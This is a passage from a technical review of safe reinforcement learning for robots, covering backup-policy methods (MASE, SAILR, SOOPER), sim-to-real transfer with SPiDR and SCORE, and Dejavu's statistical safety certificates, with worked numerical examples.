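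In two simulated navigation tasks with a safety limit of 20 per episode, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, while CPO and a Lagrangian method exceeded it during and after training. MASE's final reward was lower than theirs, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to overcautious stops that kept the agent from exploring.

MASE assumes that an emergency stop always returns the agent to the start, whatever state it is in. Wendl and colleagues object that such an action can effectively stop time. The objection is fair for most physical machines, because an emergency stop in a simulator is a reset, but a real robot has to get back to the start. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can be expensive and suggest that the agent could learn to return by itself, which they leave to future work.

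SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), relies on a weaker assumption, that the backup policy is safe from the initial state but not necessarily from every state. SAILR treats each intervention as the end of the training episode, with a penalty of 1, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. The final policy can then run without the backup. Its failure probability is at most the backup's plus ε, where ε is the error left in solving the learning problem.

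The final policy's total reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P+\varepsilon,$$

where *P* is the probability that SAILR would interrupt the comparison policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. If SAILR would interrupt the best policy with probability 0.05, the final policy could lose 10 of those 100 units, plus ε. Above 0.5, the bound is meaningless.

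Wendl and colleagues point out that SAILR's performance guarantee requires these interruptions to disappear over time, and that its theory gives no conditions under which they do. Wagener and colleagues suggest using data to improve the intervention rule, but they don't prove that this would make the interruptions disappear. SOOPER's theory does show that handovers become rarer as the model improves, but it assumes that in every state the baseline's future cost is no higher than the best policy's. That is a strong assumption for a cautious policy from a simulator. The criticism doesn't affect SAILR's safety guarantee, which doesn't require the interruptions to disappear.

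### When a handover comes too late

SOOPER and SAILR can prevent a robot from falling only if they intervene while it can still recover. Once no action can keep the robot upright, SOOPER would still hand control to the backup policy, because its forecast is above the budget. SAILR might not intervene at all. If the agent's action has a 98% chance of ending in a fall and the backup's has a 97% chance, the difference may be below SAILR's threshold.

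SAILR's relative test can also let danger build up. Suppose the threshold is one percentage point and each of 50 actions makes a fall 0.9 points more likely than the backup's action would. Every action passes, but together they can raise the probability of a fall by 45 points. SOOPER compares the total with a fixed budget, so enough small increases will trigger a handover.

For a vehicle at speed, the forecast has to extend far enough ahead to allow for braking. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from a wall, it can no longer stop in time, but MASE checks only the current step, where every action is still harmless, so it finds a safe action. By the time it finds none, the car would have to stop instantly, which is impossible. SOOPER's forecast includes the rest of the baseline's drive, so it should predict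 the collision while the car is still more than 40 metres away. If the road might be slippery and the stopping distance could be 50 metres, the handover has to happen more than 50 metres from the wall.

Even with an accurate forecast, an agent can risk a serious crash, because the forecast is an average. A 1% chance of a crash with a cost of 300 adds only 3 to the forecast. An agent that has used 6 of its cost budget of 10 may therefore take that chance, although the crash's cost would be 30 times the entire budget. Wendl and colleagues list strict limits on particular states as a problem for future work.

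A baseline may also be safe from the starting state but not from where exploration has led. A cautious walking policy, for example, may never have taken over a running robot. SOOPER can handle this if its forecast is right. Suppose the robot has accumulated 2 of the 10 units of safety cost it is allowed, and its next stride would put it in a posture from which the baseline would add 9 more. The total would be 11, which is over the limit, so the baseline takes over before the stride. But the robot may have little or no data about that posture, and the forecast then relies on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. In practice, SOOPER gets this estimate from an ensemble of neural networks, which can all be wrong in the same way.

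### Finding a baseline and knowing that it still works

All these methods need a fallback that is already safe. For some machines, the fallback can be as simple as braking, or declining to act and asking for help, but a drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air. Wendl and colleagues mostly take their baselines from simulators or recorded data, and the recorded data can also depend on a simulator. In a second test on the race car, they trained a baseline on 25,000 real transitions that they had collected by running the baseline from the simulator.

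A baseline that was safe last month may not be safe today, because tyres wear down, batteries weaken and loads change. SOOPER's theory assumes that the environment always responds in the same way, and its agent permanently discards any model that earlier data ruled out. If worn tyres make one of those models true, the agent won't consider it again, and more data won't necessarily fix this. With 6 of the budget of 10 spent, an outdated forecast of 3 more would allow an action even if the true figure had risen to 5, which would bring the total to 11.

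Such a change becomes harder to notice as SOOPER improves, because the baseline takes over less often and the evidence about it gets older. Running the baseline on purpose from time to time would provide fresh data but sacrifice some reward. A few such runs could reveal a large rise in its average cost, but little about rare failures. To show how the baseline performs when it takes over at high speed, the tests would also have to include those handovers and their risks.

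## Making a simulator-trained policy safe on first contact

A baseline policy trained only in simulation has to be safe the first time it runs on the robot. Running it there without further training is called zero-shot transfer. The agent may break any limit in simulation, so only its final policy has to be safe.

### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a simulator and the physical system respond to the same action. Contact forces, friction, motor delays and sensor noise contribute to it. The gap can be large, as in *UniBYD* (2025), where robot-hand policies succeed in over 95% of attempts in simulation but only 62% on the real robot.

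A policy's success rate doesn't measure its safety, and the gap between simulation and reality can affect the two differently. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a policy may still succeed at its task on the real machine when the assumption that made it safe no longer holds. A robot arm could still place objects accurately but press harder than its force limit allows, or avoid collisions but leave itself too little room to recover.

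A drone test in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) fits their argument, which isn't itself an experiment. When the researchers moved their policy to a second, more detailed simulator, its velocity-tracking cost differed by only 13.2%, but the deepest incursion into an obstacle rose from an average of 0.1 millimetres to 18.8, with a worst case of 97.1. The real drone then flew ten of the 100 test cases, with no incursions, but ten flights are weak evidence of safety.

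A policy can also become less successful at its task on a real robot while staying about as safe as it was in simulation. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot's success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% over 500 real trials, while its safety rate stayed at about 99%. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, which probably helped.

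*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a method that satisfies constraints with high probability throughout learning, and transfers the resulting policies to a humanoid robot and a small drone. If the learning takes place in a simulator, the safety guarantee applies only to the simulator, and extending it to the physical robot requires a separate argument.

### Training across many simulators

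The usual way to prepare a policy for the gap is domain randomization. Engineers choose a range for physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength, draw many combinations at random, and train one policy across all the resulting simulators. With a safety budget *d*, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_r^{\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d,$$

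where ξ is one combination of parameters and $J_r^{\xi}$ and $J_c^{\xi}$ are the expected reward and cost in that simulator.

The constraint limits only the average cost over simulators. Suppose the budget is 5 and a policy has a cost of 2 in nine equally likely simulators and 14 in the tenth. The average is 3.2, so the policy satisfies the constraint. If the real robot behaves like the tenth simulator, its cost will be almost three times the budget.

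Even a policy that is safe in every simulator can be unsafe on the robot, because all the simulators can be wrong in the same direction. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove this with a small example. (The first author also led the work on ActSafe.) The agent chooses once between a bold and a cautious action. It then ends up either in a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or in a state with neither. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first state has a total cost of 99. If the simulators are off by one percentage point, the figures are:

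| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance, real | Expected cost, simulated | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.51 | 0.52 | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.51 | 49.50 | 50.49 |

With a budget of 50.49, domain randomization selects the bold action, which earns more reward and just meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it on the real system. Adding more simulators with the same error doesn't help. The excess is only 2% and shrinks as the simulators improve, but the example works for any error above zero. Domain randomization alone therefore can't guarantee that a policy meets its budget.

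### How far real cost can exceed simulated cost

As and colleagues then derive a limit on the damage. Their Lemma 4.1 is

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W^{\xi}(s,a)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation. In the second, $D_W^{\xi}(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real next state, which is the average distance the simulator's predicted outcomes must be moved to match the real ones. If the simulator predicts that a car will stop at exactly 2.00 metres and the real car always stops at 2.01, the distance is 0.01. The constant $L_C$ bounds how much the expected future cost on the real system can change per unit change in state.

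The proof replaces simulated steps with real ones. Each replacement puts the robot in a slightly different state, which changes its expected future cost by at most $L_C$ times the distance between the two states. Summing these changes over the whole run, with later steps discounted, gives the factor γ/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, an $L_C$ of 1 and an average discrepancy of 0.01, the second term is 99 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.99. A policy must therefore have a simulated cost of at most 4.01 to guarantee that it meets a budget of 5 on the robot.

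The required margin depends heavily on $L_C$. When $L_C = 5$, the same discrepancy takes up 4.95 of the budget. When $L_C = 10$, it takes up 9.9, and no policy can pass. Large values of $L_C$ are plausible near hazards, where a centimetre can separate a robot standing on a ledge from one falling off it.

The bound can be tight. In the example with the bold and cautious actions, $L_C$ is 100, because the two final states are one unit apart and their future costs differ by 100. The simulators are wrong only at the first step, which has 1% of the weight in the discounted average, so the average discrepancy is 0.0001. The second term is then 99 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.99, exactly the amount by which the real cost exceeds the simulated one.

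The second term averages over the states the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can reduce its possible excess cost by staying where the simulators are accurate. SPiDR tries to train policies that do this.

### A penalty where simulators disagree

Nobody can calculate the true discrepancy without data from the real robot. SPiDR, which stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", uses the disagreement among simulators as a substitute. It gives *n* simulators the same state and action, collects their predictions of the next state, and adds up the variance of each state variable:

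$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}).$$

The agent then trains with a cost of $c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$, where λ sets the degree of pessimism.

Suppose five simulators predict that a braking car will stop at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres. The variance is 0.02, so with λ = 50 the action has an extra cost of 1. If all five predict 2.0 metres, there is no extra cost. SOOPER also penalises uncertainty, but it estimates it from models trained on real data, whereas SPiDR uses simulators with different settings.

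The training procedure is ordinary domain randomization with one addition:

1. Draw a batch of simulators to run the policy in, and *n* further simulators for each of them.
2. At every step, let the policy choose an action and run it in the main simulator.
3. Run the same action from the same state in the *n* further simulators and calculate their disagreement.
4. Record the step with its penalised cost.
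5. Train the policy on these records with any algorithm that solves CMDPs.

As and colleagues found that eight simulators in step 3 were enough to stay within budget on three simulated walking and running tasks. Training with up to 32 simulators took only slightly longer than training with ordinary domain randomization.

A simpler precaution is to train with a lower budget, but this demands the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulators are accurate. It also failed on a real race car, where As and colleagues found that policies trained with budgets of 7.5 and zero both exceeded the real limit. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation.

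### What the guarantee assumes

SPiDR's main theorem uses an ideal penalty based on the largest true discrepancy between any of the simulators and the real system. A policy that meets the budget with this penalty also meets it on the robot, because the penalty is at least as large as the second term of the lemma. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, that expected future cost changes at a limited rate, and that the discrepancy is finite.

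The formula for the ideal penalty seems to count the length of the run twice. It multiplies each step's discrepancy by γ$L_C$/(1 − γ), and the agent then adds up the penalties over all steps. In the example with the budget of 5, this would add 99 to the cost instead of 0.99. The error makes the agent more cautious, so it doesn't undermine the theorem, and engineers avoid the issue in the practical algorithm by tuning λ.

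To justify replacing the true discrepancy with disagreement, As and colleagues prove a second theorem, with three further assumptions:

- The real system's response is close to the average response of the simulators, and so is each single simulator's. "Close" means a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, of at most ε.
- The set of possible states has a limited size.
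- The simulators' predictions always differ by at least some minimum amount.

Then, for any state and action, with probability at least 1 − α,

$$\max_{\xi} D_W^{\xi}(s,a)\;\le\; C_1\,v(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+r_n.$$

$r_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. $C_2\varepsilon$ doesn't shrink, because it represents errors that remain undetected however many simulators are used. SPiDR's penalty has no separate term for these errors, so λ has to be large enough to cover them. This is possible only because the third assumption keeps *v* above zero.

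The proof's constants depend heavily on that minimum. Let the largest distance between two states be 1, ε be 0.01 and *n* be very large. If the predictions' average distance from their mean is always at least 0.1, multiplying *v* by about 22 is enough to cover the discrepancy. If the minimum is 0.001, the multiplier has to be about 15,000.

### When every simulator omits the same thing

Suppose a walking robot trails a power cable. Its designers randomize its mass, motor strength and floor friction, but none of their simulators includes the cable. On a route past a table leg, all the simulators predict nearly the same next step, so the penalty for disagreement between them is close to zero. On the real robot, the cable snags there 10% of the time and causes a fall with a cost of 100. If the route has a simulated cost of 4, it meets a budget of 5, but its real expected cost is about 14.

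The lemma still holds in this case because the true discrepancy at the table leg is large. The mistake is to use disagreement as a substitute for that discrepancy. A wet floor causes the same problem if the designers randomize friction only within the range for dry floors.

The penalty can even lead the agent towards the cable. If another route crosses a rug and the simulators use different values for the rug's friction, the penalty raises that route's cost. The agent may then take the route past the table leg because the simulators' predictions for it agree.

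If a snag is possible in reality but impossible in every simulator, the KL divergence is infinite, which violates the first assumption of the second theorem, so the theorem offers no guarantee. If the snag instead has a probability of one in a million in the simulators, the divergence at the table leg is about 1.06. Because ε has to cover every state and action, this one spot sets its value everywhere. The term $C_2\varepsilon$ is then at least 1.4 times the largest possible distance between two states, and with a penalty large enough to cover it, every action would count as potentially disastrous.

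As and colleagues call the third assumption mild because real systems have motor and sensor noise. But noise that is the same everywhere can't be used to tell the table leg from open floor. In their two-action example, for instance, all the simulators are identical, so any disagreement comes from chance. The penalty term *v* is 0.2499 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one, so the cautious action looks very slightly worse.

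SPiDR's guarantee therefore depends on the designers' judgement that their simulators leave out nothing important, and no amount of simulation can confirm that judgement. The fault here lies in the simulators, since the cost function does record the fall. Hazards missing from the cost function are a further problem.

### Planning for the worst simulator

A stricter approach is the robust CMDP, which requires a policy to meet the budget under every model in a set $\mathcal P$:

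$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p)\le d.$$

This rules out the policy with a cost of 2 in nine simulators and 14 in the tenth. If the real system is in the set, a policy that satisfies the constraint is safe on it, without a penalty or an estimate of $L_C$.

Training a policy against the worst-case simulator takes a lot of computation. Eight physical parameters with five possible values each give 390,625 simulators, and the worst one can change whenever the policy does. The worst simulator for safety can also differ from the worst one for reward. For example, a slippery floor may cause the most falls, while weak motors may slow the robot down the most. The algorithm has to keep searching for both while it improves the policy.

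According to As and colleagues, some algorithms from 2024 provably find safe policies for robust CMDPs, but such methods usually require engineers to change their training software substantially. RAMU, a more practical alternative, uses risk-averse estimates of reward and cost but has no formal safety guarantee.

A robust CMDP doesn't solve the cable problem if the set contains only the designers' simulators, since none of them has a cable. The designers could enlarge the set to include responses that no simulator produces, for example by allowing the robot to end up in any state with a probability of 1% at each step. That would cover the snag, but it would also allow a disaster on open floor. Over 100 steps, the worst-case probability of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for every policy. If disasters are severe enough that this risk exceeds the safety limit, no policy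 can meet the limit.

### SPiDR in simulation and on two robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds per task. In each, the test differed from training in ways that the training simulators had left out:

| Task | Examples of what varied in training | Examples of what changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation around obstacles | Motor strength | Damping, mass |
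| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Motor strength | Pole length |
| Four-legged running | Strength of some leg motors | Friction, body density |
| Humanoid walking | Strength of the hip motors | Friction, strength of the knee motors |
| Two-legged walking | Motor strength | Body length |
| Race car | Throttle response | Tyre forces, detailed motor behaviour |

SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks, but ordinary domain randomization did not. On the race car, SPiDR was the only one of the four methods tested to meet the constraint. The penalty exceeded the gap between training and test costs on every task, though only slightly for the walking humanoid.

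Every training simulator for the race car ignored the interaction between tyres and ground, so the cable example would suggest worse results than these. The results were better most likely because the omitted effect mattered in the same situations as the effects that did vary. Predictions from simulators with different throttle responses differ most when the car drives hard, which is also when real tyres slip. In the pole task, the differences between predictions generally grew with the force of the action and, for any nonzero force, were largest near the upright position, where small errors have large consequences. A penalty that discourages forceful, unstable movement can therefore prevent many accidents whose cause is missing from the simulators, but it would do little about a cable that snags at any speed.

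Greater variety alone wasn't enough. When the researchers widened the car's throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, ordinary domain randomization still exceeded the limit.

The hardware tests consisted of five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten per policy on a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot. The car's cost depended on the energy of its collisions. The Go1's cost was 1 for every step on which any joint came close to its limit, because excessive joint movement can make the legs hit each other.

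On both machines, SPiDR met the constraint, while ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on the real system. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because policies from ordinary domain randomization drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward in the transfer. The safety result was the same with a different learning algorithm.

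The Go1 didn't fall in any SPiDR trial. With RAMU, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This comparison is weak evidence about robust methods in general, because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomization. SPiDR was also tested in few trials. If five trained policies each ran ten, 50 trials without a fall are still compatible with an average fall rate of almost 6%.

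The way the researchers chose λ also qualifies the claim of zero-shot safety. They first estimated the size of *v* in simulation and picked a range of λ where the penalty was about as large as the ordinary cost. They then started with the largest value on the real robot and lowered it until the real cost came close to the budget. As and colleagues say that the first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later trials serve only to improve performance. The procedure is reasonable, but engineers have to judge what is large enough from their knowledge of the simulator. The good performance at a λ of 45 on the race car depended partly on real trials.

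### Routes that work only in simulation

An agent can run into a simulator's errors by accident, but optimisation can also lead it straight to them, because a shortcut that is impossible in reality can look like a good solution in simulation. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. A real barrier blocks the direct path, but the simulator doesn't include it, so an agent trained in simulation moves straight towards the barrier. The paper also gives a five-state example in which the shortest simulated route passes through a state that the real robot can't leave.

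SPiDR wouldn't necessarily help with the barrier. If it is missing from every simulator, they all agree that the direct path is clear.

Yu and colleagues' method, SCORE, starts with a base policy learned from human demonstrations on the real robot. This policy turns an observation and some random noise into an action. SCORE leaves it unchanged and trains a second policy in simulation to choose the noise. The second policy can pick the best of the base policy's actions, but it must stay within the base policy's support, which is the set of actions that the base policy takes with nonzero probability. In the light bulb example, the demonstrators went around the barrier, so the direct path isn't available.

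The researchers compared several methods on eight tasks with a robot hand, using between 8 and 24 real trials per task:

| Method | Average success in simulation | Average success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO, without a constraint | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Residual-RL, with small corrections to the base policy | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The simulated tests varied conditions more widely than the real ones, which is why the base policy did so much better on the robot. FPO did much worse on the robot, and some of its failures were dangerous. In a ball-pushing task, it learned to strike the table hard with the hand and trap the ball, a strategy that depended on the simulator's contact physics. It succeeded at that task 91.1% of the time in simulation and 20.0% of the time on the robot.

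SCORE needed 890 real demonstrations across the eight tasks, so it doesn't suit a robot with no real data. But it shows that records of people acting safely can contain information about obstacles that the simulators lack.

SCORE's theory is about completing tasks, not limiting harm. It assumes that any recombination of the base policy's actions also works on the real robot, and that the simulator ranks workable policies correctly. "Workable" means only that the robot can reach a situation and take an action there, and that action could still be harmful. For two tasks, the demonstrators deliberately included misses and drops followed by a second attempt. In a separate test on one of them, pinching a cube, such data raised SCORE's success rate from 40% to 100%, but it also meant that the constraint allowed the robot to drop the object.

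The definition of support can also be too permissive. If a base policy's actions follow a bell curve, every action has some probability, so the constraint rules out nothing. The full version of SCORE loosens the constraint further by adding a small correction to the base policy's action. Without the correction, the success rate on the robot falls to 79.2%.

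## Testing a simulator-trained policy with data from the real system

Measurements from the real machine can reveal an effect that every simulator leaves out, such as the cable that trips the walking robot. But engineers need a way to collect those measurements without running a policy that might be dangerous.

Simulated tests are still useful for choosing between policies. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three robot-arm policies in four settings, with 30 simulated and 30 physical trials per policy in each. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the physical robot in all four settings, and the correlation between simulated and physical rates of safe success was 0.88. The same kinds of unsafe outcome appeared in both, but at different rates. A correct ranking isn't enough to show that a policy meets a cost budget, because the budget limits how much harm occurs.

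Simulated tests are especially unreliable when the policy was trained in the same model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that training adapts the policy to the model's errors, which the test is meant to find.

### A certificate for one policy

SPiDR proves that its training procedure produces safe policies if the simulators meet certain conditions. An engineer with a finished policy and a particular robot can't tell from the theorem whether those conditions hold. A certificate is narrower. It states that this policy's expected cost on this robot is within the budget, with a limit on the probability that the test was wrong.

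Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, introduced a method called Dejavu for producing such certificates. They write that engineers currently decide whether to deploy a policy by judgement, or by trying out the very policy whose safety is in doubt. Dejavu instead uses recordings of a baseline policy that already runs safely on the real system:

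1. Train a new policy, the candidate, in simulation, starting from the baseline. Then freeze it.
2. Run the baseline on the real system and record its actions and costs.
3. Reweight the recordings to estimate what the candidate would have cost.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost.
5. If the bound is within the budget, make the candidate the new baseline. Otherwise collect more recordings or reject the candidate.
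6. Go back to step 1.

The candidate never acts on the real system until it has passed.

### Estimating a policy's cost before it acts

Suppose a delivery robot can pass through a doorway fast, at an average cost of 30, or slowly, at an average cost of 5. The baseline goes fast 10% of the time, so its average cost is 7.5. The candidate would go fast 20% of the time. Engineers can estimate the candidate's cost from the baseline's runs by weighting each fast run by 0.2/0.1 = 2 and each slow run by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. If 10 of 100 baseline runs were fast, the weighted average is (10 × 2 × 30 + 90 × 8/9 × 5)/100 = 10, which is the candidate's true expected cost.

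This technique is called importance sampling. For a run with many steps, Dejavu multiplies the ratios up to each step:

$$J_c(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\rho_{0:t}\,c_t\Big],\qquad \rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

Here π is the baseline, π̃ is the candidate, and $\rho_{0:t}$ is the weight of the cost at step *t*. The weights depend only on the two policies' action probabilities, which engineers can calculate. The robot's responses need no correction, because both policies would act on the same robot. The formula doesn't involve the simulator, so a poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee for candidates that pass the test, though it may produce candidates that fail.

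The estimate is impossible if the candidate might take an action that the baseline never takes, because no recording shows what that action does. The baseline must therefore act partly at random, which many hand-written controllers don't do.

The candidate policy must also be independent of the recordings used to test it. If engineers used the same recordings to recalibrate the simulator or to choose among ten candidates, chance patterns in the data could make the policy look safer than it is.

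### Checking the bound as data arrive

An average over a limited number of runs can be too low by luck, so Dejavu needs an upper bound. An ordinary 95% bound is valid when engineers fix the number of runs in advance. If they recalculate it after every batch and stop as soon as the result is good, each check adds another chance of a lucky result, and the error rate can exceed 5%. An anytime-valid bound at the same level has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, however often they check.

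Dejavu builds its bound from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each run that the weighted cost will be below some value *m*. With costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a run with cost $Y_n$ changes the capital to

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+b_n\,(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where $b_n$ is the stake. With *m* = 0.3 and a stake of 0.5, a cost of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.1, and a cost of 0.7 multiplies it by 0.8.

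If the true average cost is *m* or higher, the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.025, the target is 40. A gambler who reaches it was either very lucky or right that the average is below *m*. If every run cost 0.1, reaching the target would take 39 runs.

The upper bound $U_n$ is the largest *m* for which the capital is still below 1/α, converted back to ordinary units of cost. Dejavu promotes the candidate if

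$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^{H}c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le d,$$

where *d* is the budget, *H* is the length of a recording, and $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost per step. The second term covers whatever might happen after the recording ends. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1, it is only 0.004 for recordings of 1,000 steps, but 36.6 for recordings of 100 steps. One of the benchmarks below has 100-step episodes and a budget of 1.4, so the test can work there only if costs stop when the episode ends.

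If a candidate hasn't passed, Dejavu keeps collecting data up to a fixed maximum, but it stops earlier if the capital is growing too slowly to reach its target in time. The only possible error in stopping early is rejecting a safe candidate.

### Dividing the allowed failure probability

Dejavu builds on high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015. HCPI also tests a candidate on the baseline's data before deploying it, but it fixes the amount of data in advance and its guarantee covers one test at a time. If each test has up to a 5% chance of error, the upper bound on the chance of at least one error reaches 100% after 20 tests, so the series as a whole has no guarantee.

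Dejavu starts with a total failure probability α for all future tests and releases it in shrinking portions:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1\cdot 2},\quad \frac{\alpha}{2\cdot 3},\quad \frac{\alpha}{3\cdot 4},\;\dots$$

The portions add up to α however long the series continues. With a total of 0.05, the first three are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042.

Each portion covers all the tests that use the same baseline, which may include tests of several rejected candidates. The first candidate gets half of the first portion, 0.0125. If it fails, the next two get 0.0063 and 0.0021, and their tests can reuse the recordings that Dejavu has collected. When a candidate passes, its own allowance carries over to the next baseline's tests. If the first candidate passes, the next one is tested at 0.018, which is its own share plus the 0.0125 carried over. In a long run of successes, the allowance for each test approaches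 0.032 instead of shrinking towards zero.

Carrying the allowance over does not use it twice. If the promoted candidate is safe, its test didn't cause a failure, so the allowance is still available. If the candidate is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later mistakes don't count as further failures.

Under the method's assumptions, the probability of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the budget is at most α plus the probability that the original baseline was unsafe. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed 7.5% for the tests (α) and 2.5% for the baseline, or 10% in total. A policy with a correct certificate can still crash on rare occasions, because the certificate covers only expected cost.

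### Why large changes are expensive to certify

Because the per-step ratios multiply, small differences between the policies become large over a long run. If the candidate was 1% more likely than the baseline to take each action in a recording, the recording's weight after 200 steps is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7. If it was 5% more likely at each step, the weight is about 17,000, and this one recording can outweigh thousands of others. Ratios below 1 usually cancel some of those above 1, but the weights still spread out as runs get longer, so engineers need a lot of data to get a reliable average.

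Dejavu therefore trains each candidate with a penalty for departing from the baseline, and a large improvement requires a series of small certified ones. This suits a robot that needs fine adjustments better than one that has to learn a new gait, because the baseline may never produce the movements the new gait requires.

A candidate also needs room below the budget. From the bounds that Tangri and Calliess prove, the average number of recordings needed is at least

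$$2\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\cdot\frac{w-d}{d-J},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the allowance for this test, *w* is the largest possible weighted cost and *J* is the candidate's true cost. (This version ignores the small term for costs after the recording and assumes that no weight exceeds its cap.) In their simulated running task, *w* is about 272, the budget is 5, and the first test's allowance is 0.019. A candidate with a cost of 4 needs at least 2,100 recordings on average, and one with a cost of 2 needs at least 700. Each test could add at most 1,024, so a candidate can be perfectly safe and still have little chance of passing at its first test.

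### The bias from clipping

The bet requires costs with a known maximum, so Dejavu caps each weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments. A cost of 40 with a weight of 10 should count as 400, but counts as 109 under this cap. Capping can only lower the candidate's estimated cost. It affects the runs that are much more typical of the candidate than of the baseline, which are the most likely to show new dangers.

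The safety theorem assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. Engineers can check this by averaging the capped weights, since the average is 1 if no weight exceeds it. The averages in the three benchmarks were 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98, so the assumption failed in all three and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those runs.

Tangri and Calliess also limit the size of the error. The estimate can be too low by at most

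$$c_{\max}\sum_{t<H}\gamma^{t}\,(1-\varrho_t),$$

where $\varrho_t$ is the average capped weight at step *t*. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the error could be as large as 20, four times the budget. The loss probably grows during a run. If it rose steadily from zero to 40%, the limit would be about 4, because early steps count most. The actual error is likely to be much smaller, since the formula assumes the maximum cost wherever weight is missing. Still, an engineer who wanted a real guarantee would have to add this error to the bound, and few candidates would then pass.

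Some other learning algorithms cap the ratio at each step instead of the product of the ratios, which would be worse here. In the doorway example, capping each ratio at 1 gives an estimated cost of 7 for the candidate, whose true cost is 10. That estimate is lower than even the baseline's cost of 7.5.

### Dejavu's experiments

Dejavu hasn't yet controlled a physical machine in a published test. All three "production" systems in the paper were simulations, which differed from the training simulators in ways that made the training versions too optimistic:

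| Task | What has a cost | Budget | Change in the "production" version | Average production steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, lower mass and damping | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | Entering a hazard | 8 | Stronger motors, less damping, delayed actions | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 0.80 million |

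The researchers compared Dejavu with HCPI, SPiDR and CPO, running each method with 20 random seeds. CPO, which learned directly in the production version, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the budget. The researchers report that the other three methods stayed safe. Dejavu earned the most reward of these three, and HCPI barely improved on its initial policy.

The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the value of Dejavu's test. HCPI made each candidate with one CPO update from 64 production episodes, while Dejavu trained each one for 4.1 million simulated steps. Better candidates may explain much of the difference. SPiDR had a different disadvantage, because it used production data only in the trials that set its penalty. The data totals omit these trials, although SPiDR needed them to find a penalty that was both safe and useful.

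Twenty seeds also can't confirm a failure probability as low as 10%. Even with no unsafe deployments, 20 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

On a physical robot, the amount of data could be a serious obstacle. At 8 seconds per 1,000 steps, as in CRAX, the 8.65 million steps for PointGoal would take about 19 hours. That might be acceptable for a warehouse robot already in use, because the baseline does useful work while collecting the data. It would be much less practical for a laboratory robot that someone has to reset after every run.

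### Cautious trials on the real robot

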